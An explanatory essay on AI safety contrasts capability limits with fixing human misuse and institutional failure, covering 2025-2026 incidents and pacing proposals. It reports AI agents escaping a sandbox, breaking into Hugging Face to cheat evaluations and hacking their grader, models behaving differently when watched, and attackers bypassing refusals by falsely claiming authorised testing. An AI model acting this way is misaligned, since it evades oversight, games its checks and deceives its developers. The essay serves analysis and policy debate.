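# Limiting AI capabilities or addressing human fallibility and misuse: two framings of AI safety

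## The two framings and the terms they use

AI safety is the branch of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People in the field disagree about where most of the danger lies. Some use a capability-limiting framing. They think the danger grows with what AI systems can do, so the main task is to cap, slow or withhold their abilities. Others use a human-failure framing. They place the danger mainly in malice, mistakes, and companies and agencies whose checks do not work, and they think restricting AI does not remove those causes. The choice of framing affects which laws governments pass, which research gets funded, and how people describe past events.

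### One series of break-ins, described twice

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, a programming agent that can run commands on its own, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in about a month, according to the *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The victims included healthcare providers, and the stolen data included patient records. The agent scanned thousands of VPN endpoints (the gateways through which staff log in from outside) to find vulnerable ones. It collected passwords inside the victims' networks and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then analysed the stolen financial records to work out a suitable ransom for each victim. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal had told Claude in a standing instruction file that all of this was authorised security testing.

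This criminal threatened to publish data but did not lock anyone's systems. At hospitals, cybersecurity incidents can also disrupt care. An incident in October 2026, whatever tools were involved, forced the University of New Mexico Health System to divert ambulances and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026).

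Someone who favours capability limits will describe the 2025 case as one of a model too capable for general sale. Anthropic itself concluded that one operator could now have the impact of a whole criminal team, and that investigators can no longer infer much about an attacker's skill from an attack's complexity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes lone individuals and a state espionage operator running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year before. On this description, without that capability the criminal would again be an ordinary thief with time for only a few victims.

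The other description starts with a person who chose to extort clinics and lied to the model about it, and with victims who had left a way in. In two cases from late 2026, attackers with AI agents got in through weaknesses that would have existed without the AI. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a group that targeted an estimated 62 organisations, with AI agents carrying out the intrusions and a human operator reviewing every step. At one victim, a single reused password opened the VPN, the servers, the backups and the security management platform. ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* relays a similar finding by the security firm CloudSEK about another ransomware operator with an AI agent: every confirmed foothold came from leaked or default passwords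 or unpatched software.

As far as anyone can tell, both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different questions. The passwords explain how the attackers got in, but not how many victims the same people would have reached by hand, which is the concern of the capability-limiting description. Anthropic's evidence on that second question is limited because the company sees only what happens on its own models and chose its most notable cases for publication.

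### Capability, access and refusal

A *capability* is something an AI system can do, whether someone is using it or it is acting on its own, regardless of anyone's intent. One example is scanning thousands of gateways for weaknesses, which a hospital's security staff could use to find a weak gateway before a criminal does.

A *capability limit* restricts how able AI systems may become, or how quickly. An example would be a rule that no company may train a more able model until outside evaluators have checked the safeguards on its last one. An *access restriction* is a rule or safeguard that limits who may use an existing capability and for what. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the United States government restricted who could use them without requiring that they be made less able. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) recounts that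 an export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access. Officials cited a possible jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, that could unlock offensive hacking. Anthropic disputed this, and the government later lifted the restrictions.

Training a model to refuse changes how it tends to respond to certain kinds of request, but usually leaves the underlying ability in place. The model has to judge the person from the text it receives, and that text may be dishonest. When models refused the ransomware group that The Hacker News describes, the operator reworded the request as an authorised security assessment.

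People on both sides confuse these measures, which weakens their arguments. A critic might cite jailbreaks as proof that "restricting AI" does not stop criminals. Jailbreaks show that refusals fail, but they are little evidence against a ceiling on capabilities, because a jailbreak cannot make a model do what it is unable to do. Supporters of a ceiling make the same mistake if they cite a company's ban on a criminal's account, which shows only that access restrictions sometimes work.

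The measures also fail in different circumstances. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it can no longer withdraw access, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A ceiling that kept the ability out of the model from the start would still work after publication. But it would also deny the ability to the hospital's defenders, who can keep it under an access restriction.

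It is also unclear where a ceiling on capabilities would need to sit to prevent misuse. The misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found its more powerful Fable and Mythos-class models in only one case, an attempt at illicit distillation (training a rival model on another's outputs). This could mean that the safeguards on the strongest models work, but it could equally mean that criminals do not need the strongest models, in which case a ceiling at the 2026 frontier would have come too late to stop them. The figures are not enough to decide between these explanations, partly because Fable 5 had been out for less than three months when the period ended.

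### Four ways for things to go wrong

*Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes with the help of an AI system, as in the 2025 extortion case. An *accident* is unintended harm caused by an error in design, deployment or use. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer and user did not intend. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed such a case in the summer of 2026. Its models had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for data that would let them cheat on their evaluations.

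*Institutional failure* is harm that arises because an organisation's incentives, procedures or oversight did not work. One example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. According to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Before these findings, the crash had looked like a plain accident, and commentators had blamed the car's brittle vision system.

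These four terms can overlap. "Misuse" and "accident" describe what people intended, and "institutional failure" describes why nothing stopped the harm, so one crash can be both an accident and an institutional failure. Misalignment can overlap with the others too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats the Hugging Face break-in as a warning about misaligned systems. He thinks a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage. Domino and Weedon focus on the people involved in the same event. An outside investigation listed several human design decisions that contributed to it, and OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May.

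### Earlier classifications

By 2019, people commonly divided AI risk into misuse and accidents. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division covers only the last step in a long causal chain. Someone focused on misuse considers how the risk would change if a malicious person had different motives or less access, while someone focused on accidents considers how it would change if an engineer were more careful. They argue that in many situations changing any one person would barely change the risk, because the pressure comes from the environment everyone acts in. They called this third kind of cause structural.

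Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but still contested interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and helped cause a war that many of them entered defensively. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Similarly, if AI improves data processing enough for one state to track another's nuclear missiles and submarines, the second state may fear losing its ability to retaliate and may escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

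Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant the structural perspective to complement the other two perspectives, and it fits neither framing neatly. The ministers in the railway story may have been competent and well-meaning, so "human failure" covers the case only if it includes arrangements that push sensible people towards bad choices. The definition of institutional failure allows that. A supporter of capability limits can also cite the case, because a new capability changed everyone's incentives.

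In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify risks by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from the outcome they want to avoid and branch backwards until they have covered every possibility. The classification has six types, five of which depend on what the technology's creators intended: effects bigger than they expected, effects worse than they expected, harm to which they are wilfully indifferent, weaponisation by criminals, and weaponisation by states.

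The remaining type, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm for which no one is primarily responsible. A real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. These were narrow programs, far less capable than a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), so even modest capability can lead to a great deal of harm. In a fictional example, companies automate their management one after another because their competitors do, until the automated firms trade mostly among themselves and no longer need to serve anyone. This scenario requires both very capable AI and regulators who fail to act together. It illustrates how such harm could happen but isn't evidence of how likely it is.

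A classification by accountability will always lead back to people, or to the absence of anyone responsible, because it sorts by who is responsible. This result therefore doesn't support the human-failure framing. Domino and Weedon make the general point that taxonomies influence their users: one that sorts by features of the system points towards technical safeguards, and one that sorts by cause may point towards places to intervene along the causal chain.

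### The dispute of September 2026

The disagreement was mostly among specialists until September 2026, when it became public. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. That weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in capability. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, but within two weeks critics answered that the people building and using AI were the greater danger, or at least the neglected one.

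### Strong and weak forms

Each framing has a strong form and a weak form. "Strong" and "weak" describe how much each form claims, not how good its arguments are.

In its strong form, the capability-limiting framing treats human fallibility and misuse as secondary. It holds that once AI systems are capable enough, almost any flaw in them or their users could cause a catastrophe, so human malice and error only determine which catastrophe happens first. The strong human-failure framing contradicts this. It holds that AI systems do what people build and direct them to do, that misalignment is either negligible or another name for bad engineering, and that capability matters only in the way any tool's power does.

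The weak forms are about where additional effort should go, such as a grant, a year of a researcher's time or a legislature's attention. Someone with the weak capability-limiting view would put it into slowing or capping AI, while someone with the weak human-failure view would put it into people, institutions and defences. The two can agree completely about what caused last year's incidents and still disagree about which causes are easier to change. They could also both be right at different times, if one kind of work has been neglected and then catches up.

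Most of the people who argued in September 2026 hold weak forms of the two framings. Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism by human users alongside the loss of control over AI, and says commercial racing makes these risks worse. He says pacing does not mean halting. The first step of his plan is to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. This is a remedy for institutional failure, and it has a precedent in banking supervision. In an earlier essay, quoted by the business site Quartz, he doubted whether social and political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive.

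On the other side, Franzen (2026), a technology journalist, writes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that he fears people who use AI to hurt others more than he fears AI itself, yet he sees great value in international and industry cooperation on AI security. One of his premises belongs to the strong form, namely his belief that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. If that belief is wrong, he thinks people could fight back with comparably powerful AI systems on their side. Domino and Weedon's complaint is about priorities, since they object that talk of models crowds out questions of rights, accountability and remedy.

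Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is harder to classify. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, and especially to giving that power to the head of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A person could accept that objection and hold either of the weak forms.

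## The case for limiting what AI can do

People who want to limit AI capabilities seldom set out their argument in steps, and they do not all rely on the same ones. Most versions fit this pattern:

1. An AI system's capability sets an upper bound on the harm it can do.
2. People cannot reliably control what they cannot understand or monitor.
3. Capability is growing faster than safeguards.
4. Limits on capability would buy time.
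5. People would use that time well.

If all five are true, there is a good case for limits. But "limit" can mean three different policies, which depend on different premises.

### Ceilings, pauses and speed limits

A *permanent ceiling* is a level of capability that no developer may ever exceed. A *pause* stops development until developers meet a stated condition, such as a working method for monitoring what a model does. A *speed limit* slows the rise in capability without stopping it.

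The case for a permanent ceiling rests almost entirely on the premise that people could never control a system above a certain level of capability. If so, it would not matter how quickly safeguards improved or how people used extra time. A speed limit helps only if it slows the arrival of dangerous systems and people use the delay well. A conditional pause partly addresses this concern because development may not resume until the required work is done.

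Hardly anyone proposes a permanent limit on AI capabilities. The physicist Anthony Aguirre probably comes closest, and would stop short of building general AI that replaces people. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025), a chapter of his longer essay *Keep the Future Human*, separates what governments must prohibit from what they must manage. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) Governments would mainly prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities. They would still allow powerful general systems like those people already use, under institutions strong enough to deal with unclear cases.

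The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, takes a position closer to a pause with a very demanding condition than to a permanent ceiling. Its position, set out in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), is that superintelligence built with anything like the field's current understanding would probably kill everyone. This leaves room for building such a system once the understanding is there. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) is more explicit. Lifland, who works at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

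In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved, and a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

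In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A limit designed to keep moving isn't a ceiling, but it could still stop a developer who failed the test, and a pause doesn't have to do more than that. The bigger problem is that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin notes. Without those details, nobody can say whether any developer would ever have to stop.

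In a September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes a three-step plan to limit the pace of AI development. The first step is to place outside evaluators inside each company. This wouldn't slow development by itself, but it would let outsiders verify that a company was keeping a promise to slow down. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. The steps need not come in that order. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first, and Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, calls the unilateral measures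 modest, though also the first of their kind from any AI laboratory.

In November, Amodei (2026) followed with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. This is technically a restriction on the developer's own access, but it belongs among the speed limits because its purpose is to slow the growth of capability.

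### Capability as a bound on harm

A model's capabilities limit the harm it can do, almost by definition. A model that cannot find a weak point in a hospital's network cannot break in through it, whatever its user wants. Those capabilities are also unlikely to stay at a comfortable level on their own. Bensinger and colleagues argue that nothing halts AI progress at human ability. They give the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

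One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, the break-in at Hugging Face, depends on this premise. By his account, individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A person could doubt the dates in this forecast and still accept that the harm would grow with capability.

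Once an AI system can extend its own access, restricting its connections depends on limiting its capability. Someone might still argue for restricting connections instead, because capability is a poor guide to actual harm. The trading programs behind the 2010 flash crash could do very little, and they did so much damage only because people had connected them to the stock market. Restricting connections works for a trading program, which stays where its owners put it, but OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed test environment.

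A more difficult objection is that capability also limits how much protection AI can give. A stronger model that finds flaws for attackers can find the same flaws for the people who repair them. The premise therefore supports limiting capabilities only if harm grows faster than protection as systems improve, which is a separate claim. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne defend that claim in *AI Safety* by comparing safety to darts. Hitting a bullseye that fills a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the middle tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. They argue that safety needs this kind of precision because certain things must never happen, whereas almost any careless use of great power will cause a lot of damage.

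The darts comparison is persuasive for blunt harms, but many harms also need precision. An extortionist has to find an open gateway, while a single repair can protect every machine that installs it. A given improvement probably helps attack more in some fields and defence more in others, and the comparison doesn't show which.

### Controlling what nobody understands

Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. They think that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

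One way to read this claim is that people would have to be equally careful with a perfectly aligned system and one that merely behaved well under observation, because nobody could tell them apart. The claim otherwise seems odd, since a perfectly aligned system would pursue only the ends its developers intended. If they intended people to stay in charge, it would presumably give way when told to.

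It could also be a point about what control is. An official who signs whatever an expert puts on the desk, with no means of judging it, has the authority to decide but isn't deciding anything. A system far beyond human understanding could put everybody in that official's position, even if it always stopped on command. This reading fits the essay's opening claim that AI should keep people in control of the future. It also makes losing control a harm in itself, even if things turn out well, and someone who cares only about outcomes could reasonably reject that.

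Aguirre has a related worry that AGI would absorb power from the companies and states racing to build it, instead of giving them the power they expect.

People can reasonably depend on an aircraft without understanding how it stays up, because engineers do understand it, aircraft have a long record of flights, and an aircraft flies the same way whether or not an inspector is on board. AI models, by contrast, may behave differently under inspection. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, argues that models have become so good at recognising their situation that developers are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. If that is right, models will increasingly seem aligned whether or not they are, and a long record of good behaviour will be weaker evidence of safety than an aircraft's.

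Amodei is more hopeful. He argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants, though, that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects.

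So both accept that careful practice works fairly well now. They disagree about whether it will keep working for systems far more capable than the people checking them. Nobody has such a system to test, so current models can provide only indirect evidence. That uncertainty is a reason for Altman and Brockman's first test, which would stop a developer when monitoring fails, at whatever level of capability that happens.

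### Whether safeguards are falling behind

Amodei's other reason for slowing down is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. He says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are getting better at building the next generation of AI. He thinks this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results if it is left unchecked.

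Governments are slower still. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. By his account, AI models went in four years from barely producing a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the large AI companies. Few legislatures could draft, pass and enforce a technical law in that time, let alone revise it to keep up with the models.

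Campaigners cite OpenAI as a company whose safeguards have weakened. According to Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed such ratings. If the report is accurate, this is a bad sign, but it isn't evidence that safeguards cannot keep up, because OpenAI chose to close the team. The case therefore supports the human-failure framing.

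The word "faster" is also a problem, because capability and safety have no common unit. The premise has to mean something looser, for example that models can do more and more things for which no one has a dependable safeguard. The incidents fit that reading, and similar, less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. But developers are also running more agents, and more tests of agents, than they used to, which would produce more incidents even if each system were no more dangerous. The case for the premise is reasonable but not conclusive, and its most alarming part, the claim about recursive self-improvement, comes largely from people inside the companies.

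Amodei used to think, roughly, that if safeguards were behind, the answer was to spend more on them. He says Anthropic has always devoted a substantial part of its effort to studying and reducing the risks, but that in recent months he became convinced this was not enough without slower capability gains. A critic could still say that the industry as a whole has never tried spending heavily on safety, so no one knows how far it would get. But safety researchers need time as well as money. Some of what they study doesn't exist until a new model does, and under recursive self-improvement the next model may arrive before they have finished studying the last.

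### How much time a limit would buy

Lifland used a forecasting model of how AI research speeds itself up to estimate the effects of several speed limits. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to an AI model, assumptions Lifland calls generous.

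Anthropic has gone less far. It adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In Lifland's forecast, a 14-day wait kept up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly low. Presumably the effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so the delayed model starts from better methods.

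All these figures are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on a model of unprecedented events. Still, they show that a limit can easily seem longer than it is, and they suggest that rules about how developers use AI in research have more effect than delaying a single product.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. But a country can safely slow down alone only while it stays ahead of its rivals. Puel recounts that in January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. In November he still rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, but he now thinks democracies can slow down somewhat. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

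Lifland replies that the American lead is nowhere near many years long. Both can be right, because a lead of some months allows a delay of some months. A longer delay needs an agreement with China. Lifland would pause first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiate hard for an international slowdown. Lifland would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing to superintelligence regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

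Such an agreement would need enforcement, and Aguirre makes the most concrete proposal for it. Aguirre argues that a ban has to be international, because a developer can get around a local one by moving. The proposal is to control hardware, because anyone can copy software and send it across borders at no cost, while the most capable systems need huge numbers of specialised chips that are expensive and very hard to make. Aguirre compares these chips to enriched uranium, with the advantage that manufacturers can build controls into them. A chip could switch itself off outside an approved location. It could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a computing cluster. It could also require a new licence after a fixed amount of computation, so that a regulator could shut a model down by withholding the licence.

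A hardware limit works only while building powerful AI takes massive computation, which Aguirre describes as the only method known at present. Today's models learn from far more data than people do, so a method that needs less computation may well exist. If somebody found it, access to chips would no longer limit what people could build. A hardware limit could still delay powerful AI until then, but it would be an unreliable way to cap AI capabilities permanently.

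### What the time would be for

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with it. The models could not act coherently as agents, and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people build it badly. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. It would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

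*Personal Statement on AI Risk* doubts that pacing alone would be enough. If models recognise tests, further experiments will tell people almost nothing new about how those models would behave without human constraints, and another year of testing would mostly just reassure people. This is probably the most serious objection to the premise, because it comes from someone who shares the fear of advanced AI and welcomes outside oversight. The best answer is research that doesn't depend on behaviour. If researchers could read a model's internal workings well enough to see what it was doing, it would matter less whether the model knew it was being tested. Amodei counts looking inside models among the things that determine the risk. But this answer assumes that such methods will mature in a year or two, which nobody can promise.

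Other critics think the companies would waste the time or use it for their own benefit. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call for pacing may be sincere, but points out that a slower frontier would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but didn't delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by the company can report a problem but can't make the company fix it.

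Amodei accepts part of this. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting that the company still chooses what to include. He therefore wants outsiders to have access, and calls on governments to require it of every frontier company. Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks for a stated purpose, mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its trained parameters from theft, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). It will be hard for outsiders to judge whether the delay achieved this.

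A pause with a testable condition has an advantage over a speed limit. Under a speed limit, a company that spends the extra months polishing its products may release its next model on the same day as a company that spends them on safety, whereas a pause would hold it back until it met the condition. OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company expects periods when it will have to solve serious safety problems before going further. So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves when such periods begin and end.

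### The doomed climber

Cappelen and colleagues argue that better safety work, the usual alternative to limiting capability, makes matters worse. They ask the reader to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk won't prevent the fall. It will only let her climb higher first, so that she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

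They then put an AI system in the climber's place, with its power as the height. The argument has four premises:

1. *Certain Failure.* A safety failure will occur. For AI they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting Worse.* The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* With safety measures in place, the expected level of power at the first failure is higher than without them.
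4. *Common Decency.* If doing something makes the expected outcome worse, people shouldn't do it.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The paper presents this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The paper doesn't extend the argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make later scalpels more dangerous, whereas making an AI system seem safe may allow its developer to build a stronger one.

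Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. *Optimists* deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than danger. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, since a rarer disaster comes later and is therefore larger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first failure would kill 10,000 people without a safety measure, while with the measure any first failure would come later and kill a million. Counting only deaths in that first failure, the measure is worth having only if it gives a better than 99 per cent chance that no failure ever happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can reach such levels, because it depends on fallible people and devices and gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. Even if AI helped with defence, the balance between harm and protection would fluctuate, and a brief lapse late on could be ruinous.

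*Mitigators* accept that the climber will fall and want to soften the fall, as a net would. The paper does not object to ordinary measures such as developing antivirals against a known virus. For the largest disasters, it predicts the same obstacles, since undoing damage takes even more precision than preventing it. It concedes that some AI safety measures could be like handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber go higher but also let her grab hold as she fell, so the higher fall might be the less harmful one.

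*Holists* object to looking only at the first failure. A severe failure might teach people more than a mild one, or the benefits along the way might outweigh the final disaster. Or disaster might be coming regardless, and the smaller harms before it would still be worth preventing. If a terrorist is going to attack a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved, people should save it, even though the first attack will then be a bigger one. Those who focus on the first failure reply that the lessons may arrive too slowly, that relying on the benefits is a gamble, and that nobody can be certain of a final catastrophe. They admit that this last kind of case is complicated.

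The argument's weakest point is its assumption that failure is certain. Most people who work on AI safety don't believe that a disaster on this scale is inevitable, and without that belief the argument depends on estimates of probability, as the numbers above show. The focus on the first failure is also doubtful, since a society that has one disaster with a weak system may still go on to build stronger systems.

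The argument still helps distinguish the three kinds of limit. The chalk is dangerous because the climber keeps climbing. If something held her at four feet, the chalk would do no harm. Likewise, safety work would be purely beneficial under a ceiling on AI capability. Amodei instead wants a speed limit, so that safeguards can catch up and development can continue, which Cappelen and colleagues would see as climbing more slowly with better chalk. The same goes for Altman and Brockman's thresholds, which a developer may pass once its safeguards are good enough. Both proposals depend on Optimism in the paper's sense, so anyone convinced by the climber argument should think them inadequate. The paper lists bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the possible consequences.

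Like the low fall, the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and changed minds, though it was far too small to count as a failure by the paper's definition. It helped persuade Amodei to call for slower progress. Constantin reports that OpenAI also halted the training and testing of its strongest models for a while in September, after an agent got out of a training sandbox. Better containment might have prevented such escapes and left the whole industry overconfident. But OpenAI responded with safety and security reviews, so even this case gives little support to withholding safety measures.

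### What slowing down costs

The biggest drawback of delaying AI systems is losing the good they would have done in the meantime. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a one-year delay would mean that many people die who would otherwise have lived, and their deaths would matter as much as deaths in an AI disaster. OpenAI makes similar claims about treatments and scientific discovery, and considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Amodei's company and OpenAI both sell the technology, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But it would be inconsistent to trust them about the dangers of rapid progress and dismiss them about the benefits.

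How much is lost depends on the kind of limit. A permanent ceiling gives up the benefits that only a more capable system could provide. A speed limit postpones benefits, and the milder ones do so by weeks if Lifland's estimates are roughly right. A waiting period restricts only the use of a new model to build its successors, so a hospital or a laboratory could use the model in the meantime if the developer chose to release it. A pause could delay benefits by anything from a few months to several decades, depending on how hard it is to meet the condition for ending it.

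Limiting AI capabilities would also weaken defence. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously, and Altman and Brockman count cyber defence among the benefits AI already brings. A limit that every developer obeyed would hold back both attackers and defenders. If only some obeyed it, an attacker could use a stronger model from a developer that ignored it, while a hospital that bought from law-abiding companies would have a weaker one.

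The same problem affects the companies themselves. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and Altman and Brockman argue for shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind. If careful developers slow down and careless ones don't, the careless ones will end up with the most capable systems. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone for long. It doesn't apply to a limit that binds everyone, but the United States and China would have to agree on one, and by December 2026 they had got only as far as a hotline for reporting incidents.

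## How a capability limit would be measured

A rule that limits capability needs a measurable quantity. The four main candidates are the computation used in training, the model's pretraining loss, its scores on capability tests, and the danger thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks. These become available to a developer in roughly that order. The developer can calculate the computation before training starts, but needs a finished model to run most of the tests. The early measures suit a limit best because the developer still has time to stop, but they are also the least closely related to what the model can do.

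### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer knows the figure in advance because it has to reserve chips for a large training run. An inspector who can count the chips can estimate the figure without seeing the model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 of a debate between Anthropic and OpenAI about measurement.

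That threshold has become a poor measure of capability. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less, including some that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that this total covers the whole of training. A developer with better methods can get a stronger model from the same computation. Training on more data, meanwhile, does not always produce a markedly better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

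Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. This would bring many of those models back under the rules until further progress made the new threshold outdated too. Counting each training run separately also leaves out the large amount of computation that developers use on experiments and on generating training data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, although he still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A limit on a company's total computation would therefore be harder to get around than a limit on each run.

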